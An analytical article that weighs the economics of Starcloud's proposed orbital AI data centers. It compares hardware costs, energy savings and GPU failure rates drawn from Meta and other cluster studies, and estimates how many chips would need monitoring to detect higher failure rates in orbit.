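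In October 2026 the research firm Bernstein estimated that a 1-gigawatt data center with Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware costs $39.5 billion to build, according to Eastmoney's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). The server racks account for $26.8 billion of that, and land, buildings, and power and cooling equipment make up the rest. Spread over six years, the total is $6.6 billion a year. Electricity at 15 cents per kWh adds only $1.3 billion a year. At Johnston's figure of 8 cents for data centers on the ground, it would add $0.7 billion, about a tenth of the annual total.

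Epoch AI, a research group, models a similar site with Nvidia's previous generation of servers and estimates its cost at $8.5 million per megawatt each year. Under its assumptions about power prices and usage, electricity makes up about $590,000 of that, or 7%. The lifetime of the computers matters far more. The annual cost rises to about $13 million per megawatt if they last three years and falls to about $7 million if they last seven, a difference of about ten times the cost of electricity.

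Only about 78% of the power in Bernstein's data center reaches the racks, so the computers cost more per megawatt of computing than the $26.8 billion suggests:

| Hardware | Price | Power | Cost per megawatt of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin rack (Bernstein) | $7.52 million | 220 kW | $34 million |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (Bernstein) | $4.13 million | 120 kW | $34 million |
| Google TPU v7 system (Bernstein) | $2.69 million | 80 kW | $34 million |
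| Nvidia Vera Rubin rack (Foxconn) | $9.1 million | 220 kW | $41 million |

The power figure for the GB200 rack comes from the white paper. The higher price for Vera Rubin comes from the chairman of Foxconn, which builds servers, as Mujtaba reports in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Bernstein also used $9.1 million until it lowered its assumptions about memory and storage. Forethought's figure of $25.6 million per megawatt is now at the low end.

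At $34 million per megawatt, a 200-kilowatt Starcloud-3 would carry $6.8 million of computers. Johnston hopes to build the rest of the satellite for less than $1 million.

### Would a 10% higher failure rate cancel the energy saving?

Johnston told Sequoia Capital that if chips had "like a 10 percent higher failure rate" in orbit, it would wipe out the energy savings. Cutting the price of electricity from 8 cents to his long-term target of half a cent would save, over five years:

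$0.075 × 43,800 hours × 1,000 kW = $3.3 million per megawatt

A tenth of the computers costs $3.4 million per megawatt, so his claim is almost exactly right if orbit destroys an extra tenth of the chips as soon as they arrive. The next table shows how large that immediate loss would have to be at other prices and lifetimes:

| Cost of computers per megawatt | 3-year life | 5-year life | 7-year life |
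|---|---|---|---|
| $25.6 million | 8% | 13% | 18% |
| $34 million | 6% | 10% | 13% |
| $41 million | 5% | 8% | 11% |

Longer lifetimes help because the energy saving grows every year while the price of the chips stays the same. If the extra failures happen evenly over five years, the average failed chip has already done half its work, so Starcloud could lose about 19% of its chips, instead of 10%, before the losses cancelled out the energy saving.

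But a "10 percent higher failure rate" would normally mean that failures are 10% more frequent. If 9% of chips fail each year on the ground, 9.9% would fail in orbit. A satellite would lose only 1.8% more of its computing over five years, worth about $0.6 million per megawatt. That is less than a fifth of the energy saving, so on this reading Johnston exaggerates the danger.

He also exaggerates the saving, because half a cent isn't a realistic price for the satellites Starcloud now plans. At the five cents he has given for Starcloud-3, the saving falls to $1.3 million per megawatt, and losing 4% of the chips at the start would cancel it.

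The same weakness appears in the total cost. Forethought estimates what 1 gigawatt of computing costs over five years, counting $25.6 billion for computers in every case:

| Data center | Total over five years | Share spent on computers |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, on the grid | $37.6 billion | 68% |
| Ground, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | 70% |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | 53% |
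| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion | 73% |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion | 84% |

Even if everything except the computers were free, an orbital data center would be only 32% cheaper than one on the grid. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, the saving is $2.6 billion, or 10% of the price of the computers. Losing an extra tenth of the computers at the start would cancel that entire saving.

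### How often chips fail on the ground

Forethought starts with a Meta cluster of 16,384 H100s that had 419 failures in 54 days. That works out to 17 failures a year for every 100 GPUs, but Forethought uses a rate of 9%, probably because it counts only faults in the GPUs and their memory. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models lists 148 faulty GPUs and 72 memory faults among the 419 failures, which together come to 9% a year.

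Meta's newer figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, as H100 servers usually do, that is about 10 interruptions a year per 100 GPUs. The GPUs and their memory caused 32% of the interruptions, or 3.3 a year per 100 GPUs. Meta credits part of the improvement to isolating malfunctioning GPUs quickly. However, the same paper gives one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, or 29 a year per 100 GPUs, so Meta's own figures vary widely.

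These figures all count interruptions, and an interruption doesn't always mean a dead chip. This table groups the main causes in Meta's newer data by how operators usually fix them:

| Cause | Share of interruptions | Usual fix on the ground | Possible in orbit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software faults, timeouts and reboots | 27% | Restart | Yes |
| GPU memory | 23% | Restart, or replace the GPU if errors keep returning | Restart only |
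| Devices on the server's internal data links | 18% | Remove the server and replace the faulty part | No |
| GPU processor | 7% | Replace the GPU | No |
| Wrong numerical results | 5% | Find and remove the faulty server | Can switch it off |
| Network switches and cables | 5% | Replace the part, if a restart fails | Only with a backup link |
| Solid-state drives | 4% | Update the software or replace the drive | Update only |

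A technician might therefore have to replace hardware after roughly 35% to 60% of interruptions, depending on how many memory errors recur. A few bad machines can also cause many interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 cases of wrong numerical results to seven servers.

Other operators' records vary even more. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. In another study, of 256 GPUs, restarting could fix 73%. Starcloud could fix some of the remaining failures from the ground by switching a chip off and on.

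A server that has been removed isn't necessarily broken. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, explains that operators also remove servers that are slow or that they only suspect are faulty. When the hardware is broken, the manufacturer often has to repair it. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many cases needing such repairs. At a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips described in *SIGMA* (2025), repair time depended mainly on the manufacturer's schedule. A technician often helps most by swapping in a working server, so that the power and cooling aren't wasted.

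Newer chips may not be more reliable. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as older A100s, possibly because the H100s had more than twice as much memory. A Rubin GPU has three times as much memory as those H100s.

### Operating without repair

Starcloud doesn't plan to send robots to repair its first few generations of satellites. Johnston told McKinsey that each one will run on its own for about five years, with backups for critical systems, extra capacity in parts that wear out, and software that works around faults. If a whole satellite fails, others will take over its work. He compares this approach to large data centers on the ground, which often bypass a broken part instead of repairing it. But operators on the ground can eventually replace the part, which Starcloud won't be able to do on these satellites.

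The internal network largely determines how much computing capacity each failure removes. Suppose a satellite has 120 GPUs and runs 15 copies of a model, each spread over eight GPUs. If the wiring permanently assigns each GPU to a group, eight failures in eight different groups would stop more than half the copies. If software can combine any eight working GPUs, the same failures would stop only one copy. Starcloud would usually do better to run every GPU from the first day and let capacity decline than to hold some as spares, because an unused chip loses value as newer ones appear.

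Dead chips also need no power. By Forethought's estimates, the panels would still produce 66% of their original power after five years, while the surviving chips would need only 62%. Because demand would fall more than the panels' output, Starcloud would need no extra panels to make up for aging. With Forethought's lightest array, leaving them out would save about half a ton per satellite. Forethought mentions this possibility but doesn't include it in its cost estimate.

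At the end of its life, each satellite will leave orbit and burn up with its computers. Five years is a normal accounting lifetime for servers. According to Eastmoney, Amazon depreciates its servers over five years, Meta over four to five, and Google and CoreWeave over six. On a six-year schedule, computers that burn up after five years still have a book value of a sixth of their purchase price, or $5.7 million per megawatt. That is more than the energy saving, although five-year-old chips could resell for much less than their book value.

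The 2024 design would have wasted less equipment than the separate satellites Starcloud now plans, where replacing the chips means launching everything else again. Feilden and colleagues planned to replace old containers and keep the rest of the structure for ten years or more. A new container could have used the existing solar panels and radiators, as new servers in a building on the ground use its existing power and cooling. Replacing individual chips would still have been impractical, because a container with 300 racks of 72 GPUs holds 21,600 of them.

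### Forethought's estimate of 38% extra hardware

Forethought calculates the cost of going without repairs by compounding its 9% failure rate over five years:

1 − 0.91⁵ = 0.38

By the end, 38% of the chips no longer work. Forethought therefore adds 38% to the cost of launch and all hardware except the chips. It excludes the chips because an operator on the ground would have to buy the same replacements, but could plug them into existing power and cooling equipment.

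However, 38% is the loss on the last day. Averaged over five years, the loss is about 20%, so Starcloud would need 25% more satellites to do the same total amount of computing. The 25% figure is the better one for a fleet that launches replacements continually. Keeping a single group of satellites at full capacity until its last day would take 60% more satellites.

The following table applies both figures to Johnston's target of $5 million per megawatt for hardware, plus launch:

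| Launch price | Hardware and launch per megawatt | Cost of 25% extra | Cost of 38% extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 per kg | $6.5 million | $1.6 million | $2.5 million |
| $500 per kg | $12.5 million | $3.1 million | $4.8 million |

Even if chips failed no more often in orbit than on the ground, leaving them unrepaired could cancel between half and all of the $3.3 million energy saving. Johnston's comment about a *higher* failure rate doesn't account for this cost.

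Chip failures also lower the launch price that Starcloud needs to break even. Without failures, it would break even with a $12 million to $15 million facility financed over 20 years at a launch price of $180 to $260 per kilogram. Adding 25% more satellites to cover failures lowers that price to about $75 to $140, and adding 38% lowers it to about $40 to $100.

The true cost could be much smaller. If only 3.3% of chips failed permanently each year, as Meta's newer data suggest, Starcloud would need just 9% more satellites. Radiation, launch vibration and the temperature swings of eclipses could raise that rate. Forethought considers the net effect uncertain, which seems right.

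### The case for sealed computers

Orbit could also make some parts last longer, because it has no dust, humidity or technicians knocking cables loose. Feilden and colleagues point to Microsoft's Project Natick, which in 2018 lowered a sealed steel cylinder with 864 servers to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands. Dry nitrogen filled the cylinder, and nobody opened it for two years. Microsoft later reported that six of 855 servers had failed, compared with eight of 135 in a matching group on land. The undersea failure rate was about an eighth of the rate on land.

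This is good evidence that servers can run for years without anyone touching them. It is weaker evidence about Starcloud's satellites, because cold seawater surrounded the cylinder, while Starcloud wants to run its chips hot to save weight. Natick's servers also didn't go through a rocket launch, were exposed to little radiation, and weren't packed with modern AI chips. Nitrogen would not help with a defect inside a memory chip, and faults in GPU memory are now the largest single cause of interruptions in Meta's data.

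If dry nitrogen greatly extended the life of GPUs, operators on the ground could get the same benefit by sealing their server rooms, and they could still open them for repairs. Starcloud may gain more from testing and running chips for a few weeks before launch, since weak parts often fail early.

### How many chips Starcloud would have to watch

Detecting a small difference in failure rates takes a large number of failures. Suppose Starcloud knows the ground rate exactly and wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If *r* is the failure rate in orbit divided by the rate on the ground, the number of failures it would expect at the ground rate has to be about:

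((1.96 + 0.84 × √r) ÷ (r − 1))²

For a rate 10% higher, *r* is 1.1 and the answer is about 810 failures. At 9% a year, that takes 9,000 GPU-years, where one GPU-year means one GPU running for a year:

| Failure rate in orbit | GPU-years needed | Satellites with 120 GPUs, watched for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 9,000 | 75 |
| 37% higher | 700 | 6 |
| Twice as high | 110 | 1 |

In the middle row, an extra tenth of the chips fail by the end of five years, so Starcloud could detect a loss of that size fairly soon. A 10% increase in the failure rate itself would take much longer to detect. The computers for 75 satellites would cost about $500 million, more than Starcloud has raised so far. With Rubin chips, only about 65 GPUs would fit within 200 kilowatts, so the test would need about 140 satellites. If the normal failure rate were 3.3% instead of 9%, every figure in the table would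 be almost three times as large.

Starcloud-1's H100 has run for at most about one GPU-year, and probably much less, because its cooling system can't support continuous operation. At the ground failure rate, a single GPU has a 91% chance of running for a year without failing. Even a full year without a failure would rule out only rates above about three failures per GPU-year, more than 30 times the ground rate.

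The two Starcloud-2 satellites will add little data on this. If each carried five GPUs, they would provide ten GPU-years of operation a year, with about one failure expected. After about 18 months in orbit, Nvidia's 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy could show whether the failure rate had doubled, but SpaceX would have the data, not Starcloud.
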